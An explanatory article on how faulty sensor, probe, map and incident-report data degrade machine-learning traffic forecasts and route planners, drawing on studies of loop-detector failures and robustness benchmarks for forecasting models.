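# How poor input data degrades AI route prediction and navigation

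## What data does an AI route planner use, and how does each kind go wrong?

A route planner is software that chooses a path through a network by comparing estimates for the alternatives. On roads it usually compares travel times, and in large services such as Google Maps or China's Baidu Maps a machine-learning model estimates them. Commuters use the result to choose a road, and delivery firms use it to promise a delivery time. The planner cannot observe roads directly, so it relies on a stored map, speeds sent by sensors and phones, reports that drivers enter in an app, and closure notices published by road authorities and data companies. Any of these can be wrong, and the planner will still return a route and an arrival time that look normal.

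### From road map to route

The first kind of data is the road map, which the planner stores as a graph, a set of points with links between them. In *DuETA* (2022), a paper on arrival times at Baidu Maps, each point is a road segment, and a link joins two segments that share a junction. Each link has a direction, so the graph can represent one-way streets. A route is an ordered list of segments, usually hundreds.

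The planner also uses live measurements of recent speeds on each road segment. Some come from loop detectors, which are wire coils in the road surface that register passing vehicles. Others are probe data, which are speeds that a data company infers from the positions of phones and vehicles moving along the road.

A traffic forecast predicts the travel time for each segment at the moment the car will enter it, using these readings and records from past weeks. If c₁(t) is the forecast time to cross the first segment for a car that enters it at time t, then a car leaving at t₁ reaches the second segment at t₂ = t₁ + c₁(t₁), and the planner needs c₂ at t₂. The whole route takes c₁(t₁) + c₂(t₂) + … + cₘ(tₘ). An error in the first term therefore shifts the entry times used to forecast all the later segments.

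The last step is a shortest-path search, which looks for the list of segments with the smallest total. The classic algorithms work outward from the starting point, always extending the partial route with the smallest total so far, until they reach the destination. Large services split this step. Baidu's navigation service produces several candidate routes from the road network, and a separate model estimates their travel times. Google's published model also receives its route from an earlier system. Bad data can therefore cause errors at either stage. If the graph lacks a road or wrongly marks it closed, no candidate route will include that road, and a better forecast can't correct the omission. A wrong speed may leave the candidates unchanged but put them in the wrong order.

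The forecasting step has one well-documented, though now dated, example. *ETA Prediction with Graph Neural Networks in Google Maps* (Derrow-Pinion, She and colleagues, 2021) describes the model Google then used to estimate arrival times. The researchers divided roads into segments 50 to 100 metres long and joined about 20 at a time into "supersegments", stretches that traffic typically follows. For each segment, the model used live speeds and travel times from the last 34 minutes, in two-minute windows, and the average for the same hour and weekday over the past 17 weeks. It also used the segment's length and class of road.

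The model was a graph neural network. It turned each segment's data into a list of numbers, updated every list twice using the neighbouring segments' lists, and then converted the lists into one travel time for the whole stretch. A queue on one segment could therefore raise the predicted time for the road behind it. Google trained a separate model for each of five horizons (now, and 10, 20, 30 and 60 minutes ahead). For a long trip, the system used the first stretch's predicted time to work out how far ahead to look for the second, and interpolated between horizons. In cities such as Sydney, estimates that missed by more than a set threshold were over 40 percent less common than with the previous production system.

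Less is public about the data that current route planners use. In May 2025, after Google Maps had shown open German motorways as closed, a Google spokesperson said in general terms that its traffic data and road networks come from third-party providers, public sources and user input, according to Engadget's *Google Maps falsely told drivers in Germany that roads across the country were closed* (2025). Commercial feeds are somewhat better documented. They can include a score that marks each speed as live or historical, and a confidence level for the live speeds, according to a guide from the National Academies, the US scientific advisory body. A planner that ignores both fields treats estimates from historical averages like live measurements.

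### Noisy, missing, stale and false

Faults in all of these sources fall into four kinds, and a fix for one kind can be useless or harmful for another.

Noisy data is about right on average but inaccurate in any single reading. For example, one driver looking for a parking space can distort a speed estimate based on four cars over two minutes. Such errors fall on both sides of the true value, so averaging over more cars or a longer window shrinks them, though a longer window also makes the estimate less current. Noise also enters training through the trip records a model learns from. Derrow-Pinion and colleagues limited its influence with the Huber loss, which penalizes an error e by e²/2 up to a threshold δ and by δ(|e| − δ/2) beyond it. They set δ at 400, with times in seconds. A trip that took half an hour longer than predicted, perhaps because the driver stopped for lunch, then gets about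 40 percent of the penalty it would get under squared error (e²/2).

Data is missing when a reading never arrives. Software can easily detect a blank, but some systems record the missing reading as zero, which is harder to distinguish from real data. A vehicle count of zero may mean an empty road at 4 a.m. or a failed road sensor at 5 p.m., and a missing speed recorded as zero looks like stopped traffic.

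Stale data was accurate when recorded but no longer describes the road. Derrow-Pinion and colleagues measured its effect when they compared two crude methods with their neural network. One added up the latest two-minute speeds along a stretch of road, and the other used the 17-week averages for that hour and weekday. They tested how well each predicted trips starting immediately and trips starting an hour later. The table gives the root mean square errors in seconds per supersegment (about two kilometres of road in New York).

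| City | Live speeds, trip now | Live speeds, trip in an hour | 17-week average, trip now | 17-week average, trip in an hour | Graph network, trip now | Graph network, trip in an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 42 | 70 | 48 | 52 | 37 | 47 |
| Los Angeles | 48 | 79 | 53 | 60 | 40 | 50 |
| Tokyo | 64 | 81 | 64 | 68 | 52 | 60 |
| Singapore | 45 | 76 | 58 | 61 | 37 | 51 |

Fresh live speeds were more accurate than the averages in all four cities, though only slightly in Tokyo. An hour later, they were the least accurate of the three in every city. A planner that keeps using an old live reading can therefore do worse than one with no live reading at all. Over shorter periods, the loss can be too small to notice. Google stored its predictions in a lookup table and found no measurable harm from refreshing it every two minutes instead of every 15 seconds. However, that test doesn't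 show how old the speeds behind the predictions already were.

False data describes a state the road was never in. Examples include a hoax accident report, an open road shown as closed, and a count from a detector that registers every lorry twice. Maheshwari (2020), in the master's thesis *Network Sensor Error Quantification and Flow Reconstruction Using Deep Learning*, distinguishes false data from noise by separating systematic from random error, and argues that only the systematic part measures how faulty a sensor is. Maheshwari adds that a detector that is wrong by a steady proportion still carries information, which most repair methods discard along with the detector.

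One kind of data fault can also turn into another inside the system. If a live feed drops out and the software repeats the last value it received, missing data becomes stale data, and it is impossible to tell from the value alone that it is old.

### Loop detectors

Loop readings matter most to researchers and the agencies that run motorways. The best-known archive is California's Performance Measurement System (PeMS), which belongs to the state's transport department, Caltrans. *Health of California's Loop Detector System* (Rajagopal and Varaiya, 2007) traces a reading from the road to the control room. The coil in the asphalt connects to a roadside cabinet, where a card turns its signal into a vehicle count and an occupancy (the share of time a vehicle sits over the coil) every 30 seconds. A controller packs these into a message, and a modem sends it over a phone line, an optical fibre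 or a mobile network. A computer at the traffic centre collects the messages and passes a copy to PeMS. A healthy detector delivers 2,880 samples a day.

Any link in that chain can fail, and the failures look much alike at the receiving end. Missing data may mean a cut coil, a cabinet without power or a dropped phone line. It may also result from a clerical error, because PeMS discards any message whose identifier is not in its configuration table and assumes that a listed detector has failed if it sends nothing. Many detectors failed and then recovered without anyone visiting them, which Rajagopal and Varaiya attribute mostly to the communication network. In the San Francisco and Los Angeles districts, the communication protocol did not resend lost messages. In the 27 months to March 2007, 24 percent of detectors in the San Francisco district and 16 percent in the Los Angeles district never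 worked.

Even when a detector sends data, the data can be wrong. Maheshwari lists double counting of cars that change lanes, weather, damaged pavement and transmission errors among the causes. A coil can also stick at one value for hours. Researchers screen for errors such as a positive vehicle count with a speed of zero, which is impossible because cars must move to pass over the coil.

Rajagopal and Varaiya found that only 60 percent of California's detector network gave reliable measurements on a typical day in 2005. Recent figures for the state's big urban areas are no better. In Los Angeles and Ventura counties, 76.8 percent of loop detectors were out of operation at the end of June 2025, according to Caltrans' *District 07 Mobility Performance Report* (2025). The share was 50 percent of detectors in San Bernardino and Riverside counties (Caltrans, *District 08 Mobility Performance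 Report*, 2025) and 47.3 percent of loops around San Francisco Bay (Caltrans, *District 04 Mobility Performance Report*, 2025). In the San Diego district, about 5 percent of detectors counted as failed on a given day in late 2005, which Rajagopal and Varaiya credited to a history of good maintenance. Caltrans' *District 11 Mobility Performance Report* (2025) puts the share at 43 percent.

These figures are for districts in the most populous parts of the state, so they are a poor guide to quieter regions. The comparison across twenty years is also rough because the set of detectors has changed. The rates include only faults that PeMS can detect. Its tests did not check accuracy when Rajagopal and Varaiya studied them, and the researchers thought that adding such a check would make the network look significantly worse.

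Repairs have been slow. In the twelve months from December 2005, Caltrans crews made 9,310 visits to detectors, and two-thirds of the visited loops showed no improvement. Caltrans is now also trying software. In a project due to end in November 2026, a contractor is building a machine-learning model to fill gaps in the state's traffic data without buying more sensors (Caltrans, 2026). If it works, some of the data used to make forecasts will be predicted rather than measured, so it will be important to label the predicted values.

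### Probe data

Phones and vehicles supply traffic data, called probe data, from roads where no agency has installed sensors. The National Academies' *Data Fusion of Probe and Point Sensor Data* (2024) reports that Utah found probe data let it monitor traffic across the whole state, which its roadside sensors alone could not do, and that it now combines the two with machine-learning models. But a probe speed takes time to reach a planner, because a company must first collect positions, assign them to a road, compute speeds, average them over the vehicles on the segment and publish the result, typically once a minute.

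Wang, Hamedi and colleagues measured how far vendors' GPS-based speed data lagged behind real traffic on motorways in South Carolina, New Hampshire and North Carolina (*A Cross-Vendor and Cross-State Analysis of the GPS-Probe Data Latency*, 2017). They got true travel times from sensors at both ends of each stretch, which picked up Bluetooth and Wi-Fi signals from passing devices, and found 116 episodes in which traffic slowed sharply and recovered. For each episode, they shifted the vendor's speed curve back in time, minute by minute, until it best fitted the true one, and took that shift as the delay. The average delay, depending on the state, was 2.5 to 3.0 minutes for one vendor, 3.4 to 4.3 for another and 6.0 to 7.5 for the third. An earlier study by other researchers, which used loop detectors for comparison, had found an average delay of 6.8 minutes, and more than ten in many cases.

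The planner keeps sending cars into a queue if the traffic feed is late to register a slowdown, and keeps them off a cleared road if the feed is late to register the recovery. Wang and colleagues found no general rule about which delay is longer. The slowest vendor's feed took longer to register the slowdown than the recovery in 68 percent of episodes, compared with 42 percent for another vendor.

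The delay has since shrunk. The Eastern Transportation Coalition, a partnership of 19 US states and the District of Columbia, ran a new test in December 2023 on a busy motorway in Atlanta. Its report is available from TomTom (2024), a mapping company whose data did best in the test and which added its own summary at the front. This time the Coalition asked vendors to send their speeds live to its server, so that nobody could adjust the timestamps afterwards, and two of the five did. When congestion began, those two feeds lagged by an average of 1.1 and 2.4 minutes, compared with 3.4 to 7.1 minutes in the Coalition's previous round of tests. A car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour covers about four kilometres in 2.4 minutes, which can be enough to pass the last exit before a queue.

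Those figures come from favourable conditions. The Atlanta road carries about 128,000 vehicles a day, and the jams in the test lasted about an hour or more. The Coalition also timestamped each true travel time at the end of the trip rather than the start, which makes the lag look shorter, and it warned against comparing its figures with vendors' own claims for that reason. The test does not show how late the data is on a small road or for a jam that clears in fifteen minutes.

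Few of the vehicles on small roads report any data, which is a more basic problem than delay. TomTom's own documentation, *Accuracy and Validation 2025*, states that only a fraction of vehicles contribute data, and that the fraction may be high on an urban motorway and very low on a minor rural road. Averages from one or two vehicles are noisy, and a road with no reporting vehicles has no average. Google's 2021 system reflected this gap. Its million or so supersegments covered freeways, main roads and popular short cuts, while simpler models handled the other roads one segment at a time. A data supplier can also fail. Wejo, which sold vehicle positions to at least one of the Coalition's vendors, went bankrupt in 2023, and one purpose of the Atlanta test was to check whether the data had got worse. Every vendor still met the accuracy specification on the motorway tested.

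The third problem with probe data is that the software may assign a car to the wrong road. Satellite positioning on an ordinary phone is accurate to within a few metres at best, and worse among tall buildings, so a car on a motorway can appear to be on a service road beside it, or the reverse. Fast traffic on the motorway can then make the service road look clear, or a queue at the service road's traffic lights can make the motorway look jammed. Even the Coalition's engineers had to place their Bluetooth sensors carefully to avoid picking up cars on parallel roads.

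A related error can occur even when the road is correctly identified. On the approach to a busy exit, one lane may stand still while the others flow, so the average speed matches neither group of cars. Derrow-Pinion and colleagues dealt with this by using the speed for the particular turn a route takes. The National Academies' guide still lists lane-by-lane speeds as difficult for probe-data companies.

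### Maps, closures and reports

A speed reading is replaced after a few minutes, but a road segment in the graph stays the same until somebody edits it. Maps can therefore become outdated without anyone noticing. When a street becomes one-way, a bridge is removed or a new bypass opens, the planner keeps using the old network. Keeping a road that no longer exists is a more serious error than leaving out a new bypass, because it can send drivers somewhere they cannot drive rather than just delay them.

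Closures are temporary edits laid over the map, supplied by road authorities, companies that collect and resell notices, and drivers. The feed may miss a closed road, or it may list an open road as closed because the notice was mistaken from the start or nobody withdrew it when the roadworks ended. In the German case of May 2025, the false closures lasted only a few hours, and Engadget reported that it was unclear whether a malfunction in Google's software or something more deliberate had caused them. A false closure is a more serious error than a wrong speed because the planner excludes a closed road entirely but still compares a slow one with the alternatives.

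Drivers' own reports of crashes, hazards and roadworks are the least controlled input. Anyone with the app can file one, so the service needs a way to remove reports that are false or out of date. Google Maps asks other users to confirm a hazard, and an unconfirmed report normally expires by itself. In October 2026 that expiry stopped working in parts of the United States. McNeal (2026), in *Google Maps is flooded with incident reports that won't go away*, described alerts that stayed up for hours or days, on phones and on the web, around Chicago, Indianapolis, Minneapolis and Iowa City. The evidence is a handful of user complaints plus what McNeal saw on the map, and the cause was unknown at the time of writing. McNeal did not establish whether the leftover crash reports affected routes or only cluttered the screen. The failure is still a clear example of stale data, because the reports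 may all have been accurate when drivers filed them.

By contrast, a fault the previous July appeared, from outside, to affect only the display of traffic data and not the route planner. Google Maps stopped drawing the coloured lines that show how heavy traffic is, even for users who had switched that layer on. Schenck (2026), in *Google Maps has fixed its traffic glitch*, noted that the app still behaved as though it had the traffic data, and that the lines came back temporarily while it was giving directions. People who opened the map for an overview could not tell from the screen whether the planner still had the data. Google deployed a fix within about a day.

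## How much worse does a traffic forecast get when sensors fail?

When a tenth of the road sensors fail, the error of a typical research model for traffic forecasting roughly doubles, and the error of one of the most accurate models can quadruple. Hamad, Mutahir and colleagues (2026) found this in *A Sparsity Analysis of Traffic Forecasting Architectures* by training four models on complete data and then cutting off some of the sensors at the moment of prediction. Part of the increase probably comes from how the software records a failed sensor, and error seems to grow much less in models trained on data with such gaps.

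### Cutting off sensors at the moment of prediction

Hamad and colleagues used two public extracts from PeMS, California's archive of detector data. PEMS04 covers 307 measuring stations around San Francisco Bay in January and February 2018, and PEMS08 covers 170 stations around San Bernardino in July and August 2016. Each station records flow (the number of vehicles that passed), average speed and occupancy every five minutes. The models use one hour of these readings to predict the next hour in twelve five-minute steps.

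The four models have different designs. DCRNN combines a graph neural network, the type of model Google described in 2021, with a recurrent network, which processes the time steps in order. D2STGNN is also a graph network, but the links it learns between sensors change with the traffic instead of following a fixed map. Trafformer is a transformer, which weighs all the readings against one another. Mamba4Traffic is a state-space model, which carries a running summary of the sequence from one step to the next. Five of the study's six researchers had developed Mamba4Traffic, so its good results deserve some extra caution, although the code and trained models are public.

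After training the models, the researchers picked a share of the sensors at random, replaced all their readings with zeros, and ran the models on the test data without retraining them. They raised the share from zero to 100 percent and averaged the results of three random selections at each level. The same sensors stayed at zero throughout each run.

Flow, speed and occupancy have different units, so the researchers put them on a common scale before averaging their errors. They converted each value x to z = (x − μ)/σ, where μ is the variable's mean in the training data and σ its standard deviation. The error is the average distance between the predicted and the true z over all sensors, all twelve steps and then the three variables. An error of 0.1 means that the forecast misses by a tenth of a standard deviation on average, which is about 0.8 miles per hour for speed on PEMS04. A forecast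 that always repeated the long-run average would have an error of about 1 at most, because the average distance from a mean is never larger than the standard deviation.

A model's breakdown point is the share of silent sensors at which its error passes the limit for a usable forecast. The study bases that limit on a guide for US transport agencies, which treats 10 percent as the usual upper bound on error in speed and traffic volume for traffic management and planning. In the converted units, 10 percent of a variable's mean is 0.10 × μ/σ. On PEMS04 that gives 0.13 for flow, 0.11 for occupancy and 0.77 for speed. These average about a third, and the study sets the limit at 0.33. On PEMS08 the limit is 0.42.

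| Data and model | All sensors working | 10% silent | 20% silent | 50% silent | 100% silent | Breakdown point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS04, D2STGNN | 0.159 | 0.666 | 1.347 | 3.078 | 4.097 | about 4% |
| PEMS04, Mamba4Traffic | 0.167 | 0.320 | 0.466 | 0.949 | 1.721 | about 11% |
| PEMS04, DCRNN | 0.218 | 0.408 | 0.589 | 1.107 | 1.816 | about 6% |
| PEMS04, Trafformer | 0.229 | 0.412 | 0.529 | 0.951 | 1.335 | about 4% |
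| PEMS08, D2STGNN | 0.158 | 0.391 | 0.572 | 0.921 | 1.365 | about 11% |
| PEMS08, Mamba4Traffic | 0.164 | 0.316 | 0.487 | 0.960 | 1.766 | about 16% |
| PEMS08, DCRNN | 0.229 | 0.433 | 0.644 | 1.051 | 1.433 | about 9% |
| PEMS08, Trafformer | 0.259 | 0.394 | 0.485 | 0.642 | 0.928 | about 12% |

With every sensor working, D2STGNN had the lowest error on both data sets, slightly ahead of Mamba4Traffic. With 10 percent of the sensors sending no data, it had the highest error of the four models on PEMS04. At 20 percent, its error there was 1.347, so repeating the long-run average for every road would have been more accurate. Its accuracy fell much less on PEMS08, and the study does not explain why.

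The breakdown points are low. On PEMS04, D2STGNN and Trafformer both break down when 4 percent of stations are lost, or about a dozen out of 307. D2STGNN's error starts far below the limit but climbs steeply, while Trafformer's starts much closer to the limit and grows slowly. If most of the network failed, Trafformer would be the best of the four models on either data set.

The damage can also grow as the forecast extends further ahead, which matters for a long trip. With 10 percent of the PEMS04 sensors sending no data, D2STGNN's error was 0.430 for traffic five minutes ahead, 0.637 at 45 minutes and 1.098 at an hour. Mamba4Traffic's error rose only from 0.291 to 0.326 over the same range. On PEMS08, however, D2STGNN's error fell slightly as the forecast extended further ahead.

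### How far to trust the breakdown points

Hamad and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Their evidence is a correlation of about −0.65 across four models on each data set, and four points are too few to establish a trend. Their measure of robustness also favours this conclusion because it divides a model's error under failure by its error with full data, so the same extra error gives a more accurate model a worse score. For example, an extra error of 0.2 multiplies an error of 0.16 by 2.25 but an error of 0.23 by only 1.87. The breakdown points do not have this problem, and they give no clear support to the trade-off, since Mamba4Traffic was nearly the most accurate model and also the last to break down.

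The averaged limit hides large differences between the three variables. The published averages imply that all four models miss the 10 percent mark for occupancy on PEMS04 even when every sensor works, but the generous limit for speed offsets this in the average.

Speed is the variable a route planner needs most, and its 10 percent limit on PEMS04 is 6.3 miles per hour. The study gives errors by variable only as a weighted average over failure levels from zero to 35 percent. Low levels get most of the weight because US rules on real-time traffic information require 90 percent availability. In that average, which has about 11 percent of sensors missing, the speed error is 4.3 miles per hour for Trafformer, 4.5 for Mamba4Traffic, 5.0 for DCRNN and 6.7 for D2STGNN, compared with 1.6 to 2.2 for the four models with full data. Three of the four therefore stay within the limit on average, and their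 breakdown points for speed alone would probably be at higher failure levels than the published ones.

An error of 6 miles per hour matters much more in slow traffic. It changes the time needed to drive a mile by about five seconds at 63 miles per hour, and by more than a minute at 15. The researchers hope that the breakdown point can serve as a kind of safety rating for forecasting models. It works for comparing models on the same data, but it is based on an average over three variables and all traffic conditions, which is too coarse to certify a model as safe.

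The breakdown points can't be compared directly with the share of California's detectors that are out of operation. In mid-2025, about half of the loop detectors were not working in the two districts that PEMS04 and PEMS08 come from, several times the share at which any of the four models broke down. But an operator who knows that a detector has been out of operation for a year can leave it out and train the model on the rest. The breakdown points apply to detectors that drop out after training, and no one has published a count of those. The number is unlikely to be tiny, since Rajagopal and Varaiya found that many California detectors failed and then recovered without a repair visit.

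### Why a dead sensor looks like a standstill

The study records every failed sensor as a raw reading of zero, because failed detectors often appear that way in the PeMS data sets. The software then converts each reading to standard deviations from the mean before passing it to the model. On PEMS04, the mean speed is 63.44 miles per hour and the standard deviation is 8.25, so a zero is 7.7 standard deviations below the mean. On PEMS08, a zero is 9.7 below. By comparison, a reading of 20 miles per hour on PEMS04 would be only 5.3 below. The slowest speed in the PEMS04 statistics is 3 miles per hour, so a zero is below any speed in the models' training data.

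The zeros for flow and occupancy are less extreme. They lie 1.3 and 1.1 standard deviations below the mean on PEMS04, about what a detector registers on an empty road at night. The model therefore receives a speed that indicates an extreme standstill, along with a flow and an occupancy that indicate no traffic.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Merlin* how gaps coded as zero harm a forecast. In the PEMS04 dataset, for example, the zeros break up the daily rhythm of traffic and add sudden drops and flat lines that never happened on the road. Forecasting models easily learn these artefacts instead of the real pattern.

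Hamad and colleagues did not measure how much of the fragility comes from using zero for missing readings. They mention two alternatives, repeating the sensor's last reading and entering its average, but leave both for later work. Their figures still allow a rough estimate. Suppose D2STGNN kept its normal error of 0.159 on the working sensors and predicted zero for the dead ones. Those zeros would miss, on average, by the average reading, which is 3.36 standard deviations across the three variables on PEMS04. With 10 percent of the sensors dead, the overall error would be 0.9 × 0.159 + 0.1 × 3.36, or 0.48, but the measured error was 0.666. The false zeros therefore probably also worsened forecasts for working sensors, which can easily happen in a graph network because each sensor's forecast draws on its neighbours' readings. The same calculation gives 0.49 for Mamba4Traffic, whose measured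 error was only 0.320, so that model must partly discount the zeros.

If the software predicted the long-run average for each dead sensor, the error on those sensors would be about 1 at most. With 10 percent of sensors dead, D2STGNN's overall error would then be 0.9 × 0.159 + 0.1 × 1, or 0.24, and it would stay below the limit until about 20 percent of the sensors had failed, instead of 4 percent. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that losing one sensor does not harm forecasts for the roads around it, but it suggests that most of D2STGNN's lost accuracy at 10 percent comes from the false zeros and not from the missing information.

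The results for the separate variables give weaker evidence. If the extreme speed value did most of the harm, speed forecasts should worsen most. They did for DCRNN and Mamba4Traffic on PEMS04, where speed errors nearly tripled while occupancy errors rose by less than a third. But D2STGNN's occupancy forecasts worsened more than its speed forecasts. The experiment can't isolate the effect of the speed value, because all three variables of a silent sensor went to zero together.

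An older experiment offers a better comparison because it also coded gaps as zeros. In *Graph Convolutional Networks for Traffic Forecasting with Missing Values*, Zuo, Zeitouni and colleagues (2022) tested DCRNN and eleven other existing models on speed data from the San Francisco Bay area (PEMS-BAY) and Los Angeles (METR-LA). The models appear, from the description, to have trained on data with the same kinds of gaps, and the training procedure ignored missing values when it scored the forecasts. When affected sensors were silent for the whole input hour, DCRNN's average error on PEMS-BAY was 1.83 miles per hour with 10 percent of the data missing and 2.07 with 40 percent missing, an increase of 13 percent. In the 2026 study, the error of the same design more than doubled between those two levels. The most likely main cause of this difference is training, because a model that has seen many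 false zeros can learn to give them little weight. Training may not explain the whole difference, since the experiments also differ in their data and in how they distributed the gaps.

### Clustered outages, stuck sensors and noise

When failed sensors are chosen at random, most of them still have working neighbours. Real outages often cluster. If a shared cabinet or phone line fails, several detectors along the same stretch can stop reporting at once, leaving a model that relies on neighbouring readings with none to use there. Hamad and colleagues acknowledge this and defend random selection as the most general case, but it is probably also a mild one for a given share of failed sensors.

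The length of the gaps in sensor data can affect a forecast as much as the number of missing readings. Zuo and colleagues compared gaps lasting a single five-minute reading with gaps covering the whole input hour. With 40 percent of the readings missing on PEMS-BAY, SGMN, an older model built for missing data, had an average error of 2.45 miles per hour when the gaps were short and 14.62 when they were long. Most of the newer graph networks lost only about a tenth more accuracy with long gaps than with short ones. The percentage of missing data is therefore a poor guide to how well a model like SGMN will perform unless the length of the gaps is also known.

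The 2026 study also leaves out detectors that keep sending data after they have failed, such as those stuck at a constant value or giving impossibly high readings. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of faults with a test suite called SensorFault-Bench. One of its four data sets, Traffic, contains hourly occupancy from 862 motorway sensors in the San Francisco Bay area. The suite corrupts only the model's input readings and leaves the true outcome unchanged, so any extra error comes from the fault.

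The suite includes eight faults and applies them one at a time. Four alter the values: a sensor may drift by up to 0.75 standard deviations, its readings may shrink to as little as a quarter of their normal swing, random noise of up to one standard deviation may be added, or a single reading may jump by up to 7.5 standard deviations. Two faults stretch or compress part of the record in time. In the last two, some sensors freeze at their last reading, or every sensor has a gap at the same time, lasting up to half the input period. The strength of each fault varies at random from zero to its maximum. For most faults, the number of affected sensors grows with the strength, up to half of all sensors. The main score is the ratio of a model's squared error under its worst fault to its squared error on clean data.

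On the Traffic data, frozen sensors and gaps did more harm than noise or drift. For air quality and wind power, where the models predicted a single quantity, noise did the most harm. Windmann and colleagues found a likely explanation in a fourth data set, from an electricity transformer. Gaps and frozen sensors usually did the most harm when the models had to predict all seven measured quantities, but faults in the values did the most harm when they had to predict only the oil temperature from the same inputs. Forecasting traffic for a whole network resembles predicting all seven quantities, because the forecast has to cover roads whose sensors have failed.

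PatchTST, a transformer, had the lowest error on clean Traffic data but was the second most sensitive to faults. ModernTCN, a convolutional network, had a clean error about a quarter higher (0.575 against 0.453) but a lower error under its worst fault. The most sensitive model was Chronos-2, a general-purpose model that forecasts new data without being trained on it. These results independently support the warning that accuracy on clean data is a poor guide to behaviour during a failure, but they don't show that accurate models are always fragile. On the air-quality data, one model had the lowest error both with and without faults.

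A model can be inaccurate even if sensor faults raise its error relatively little. The simplest method in the comparison repeats the occupancy measured at the same hour the day before. The fault that affected it most raised its error on the Traffic data by only 21 percent, but its error on clean data was almost three times PatchTST's.

These tests use simulated faults and forecast four days ahead from four days of hourly data. A route planner usually needs a forecast for the next hour, which depends most on the last few minutes of data. The faults may rank differently for these shorter forecasts.

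Lin, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Grained Temporal-Spatial Graph Learning for Stable Traffic Flow Forecasting*, tested how noise and missing data affect shorter-range forecasts, up to 45 minutes ahead, on the same two California data sets. They added random noise at five levels in one test and replaced 10, 30 or 50 percent of the data with zeros in another. Their model combines a graph network, which captures local links between sensors, with a transformer, which looks for similar traffic in distant parts of the network, such as two transport hubs. It handled both noise and gaps better than the models they compared it with, by a large margin for gaps. Their undamaged data was cleaner than what a traffic centre receives, because they kept only working days and filled existing gaps by drawing a straight line between neighbouring readings. They also describe subtracting the mean from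 the data without dividing by the standard deviation, so it is unclear how strong the added noise was compared with ordinary variations in traffic.

### Filling the gaps before forecasting

The obvious remedy is to estimate the missing readings before running the forecast, which engineers can do without changing the forecasting model. But nobody knows the true values, so the software can pass on a wrong estimate as if it were a measurement.

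Yang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multivariate Time Series Forecasting with Missing Values*, tested whether filling in missing readings improves forecasts. They removed 20 to 70 percent of the readings from several data sets, then ran seven forecasting models on both the incomplete data and the same data with the gaps filled by a neural network called TimesNet. On the traffic data set PEMS-BAY, filling the gaps increased the average error for six of the seven models. The error for one of them, iTransformer, rose from 0.107 to 0.125 (the data were rescaled, so these are not miles per hour).

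On METR-LA, filling in missing data reduced the mean absolute error for six of the seven models but increased the mean squared error for six of the seven. Squaring gives large errors much more weight, so filling in the data seems to have improved the typical forecast while making the worst ones worse. That trade-off would be bad for a route planner if the large errors occur when traffic suddenly jams, but the study does not report when they occurred.

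The experiment may have made filling look worse than it is, because TimesNet learned to fill gaps on data with 10 percent missing and then had to fill data with up to 70 percent missing. The researchers were also promoting an alternative, a model that forecasts directly from incomplete data, and it beat all the others on both traffic data sets. However, their criticism of filling is not based only on this experiment.

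Zuo and colleagues had reached a similar result with simpler methods. They replaced the gap-handling part of their model, GCN-M, with one of three standard ways of filling gaps and compared the results with the original. The table gives the average error, in miles per hour, of forecasts over the next hour when the data had a mixture of short and long gaps.

| Method | PEMS-BAY, 10% missing | PEMS-BAY, 40% missing | METR-LA, 10% missing | METR-LA, 40% missing |
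|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the sensor's observed readings | 1.72 | 1.97 | 3.24 | 3.76 |
| Line between the readings before and after | 1.74 | 2.06 | 3.19 | 3.81 |
| Repeated statistical estimates (MICE) | 1.75 | 1.95 | 3.14 | 3.72 |
| GCN-M's built-in handling | 1.65 | 1.69 | 3.08 | 3.23 |

The choice of method made little difference when 10 percent of the data was missing, but at 40 percent, all three filling methods were at least 15 percent worse than GCN-M's built-in handling. Some of GCN-M's advantage may come from having more data, because the part that the researchers removed for the comparison also supplies data from previous days and weeks.

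Filling gaps does no harm to complete data unless the software mistakes a true zero for a gap and overwrites it. Filled values can also harm a model that learns from them. Yang and colleagues tested this on air-quality data with natural gaps. They trained eleven models on the original data and again on a filled version, and scored them only on readings that sensors had taken. All eleven were less accurate after training on the filled version, by between 6 and 19 percent.

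### Models that handle gaps themselves

GCN-M (2022) is an early example of the alternative. It receives the readings along with a record of which ones are missing. For each gap, it combines the sensor's last reading, the sensor's average over the past hour, the reading from the nearest working sensor and the average of several nearby sensors. As the last reading gets older, the model shifts weight from it to the sensor's average. It then looks for similar patterns in recent hours and at the same time of day in recent days and weeks. The model learns how to weigh all these sources while it is being trained to forecast.

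On PEMS-BAY, the error in forecasts an hour ahead rose from 1.95 miles per hour on the nearly complete original data to 2.06 with 40 percent missing. The error in 15-minute forecasts rose from 1.33 to 1.45. On METR-LA, the errors rose by no more than 3 percent.

Zuo and colleagues found that, on clean data, GCN-M was nearly as accurate as MTGNN, one of the strongest models of the time, which treats gaps as zeros. The two were level on PEMS-BAY for forecasts an hour ahead. On METR-LA, GCN-M's error was about 4 percent higher at five minutes and 1 percent higher at an hour. The METR-LA data isn't quite clean, though, since about 8 percent of its readings are already zeros. The larger drawback was computing time, since each pass through the training data took GCN-M about three times as long as MTGNN. With only 10 percent of readings missing, MTGNN was usually still more accurate, so GCN-M's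 extra machinery helped mainly when gaps were common.

Handling gaps does not make up for a weak forecasting model. The same study included several older models that estimate missing readings as they go along. With 40 percent of the PEMS-BAY data missing in long gaps, one of these, GRU-I, had an error of 2.71 miles per hour, compared with 2.07 for DCRNN, which treated the gaps as zeros. On the original data, GRU-I was also about a third less accurate than GCN-M for forecasts an hour ahead.

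Models designed from the start for places without sensors can tolerate far more missing sensors. *Metropolis-Scale Resilient and Trustworthy Traffic Flow Inference Using Multi-Source Data* (2026) combined fixed sensors with probe data and tested how many locations could lack a sensor before the average error in traffic flow there exceeded 30. Its model stayed within that limit until 80 percent of the locations had no sensor, while the next best model exceeded it at 60 percent. These figures are not comparable with the breakdown points of 4 to 16 percent, because the limit is different and the model was built to expect gaps. They do show that missing sensors need not ruin a forecast, though failures the model isn't prepared for are harder to handle.

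### Training on damaged data

Researchers can prepare a model for sensor failures by deliberately damaging some of its training data. Hamad and colleagues recommend silencing random sensors during training as the next step for research, but they did not try it. Windmann and colleagues tested a related method, fault augmentation. They trained five models on seven kinds of simulated fault, then tested them on the eight faults in their suite, which differed from the training faults so that a model could not succeed by memorizing the test. On the Traffic data, models trained this way were less sensitive to their worst fault, and the result held when the researchers repeated the training from other random starting points. On the air-quality and wind-power data, the models were less sensitive in some runs and more sensitive in others.

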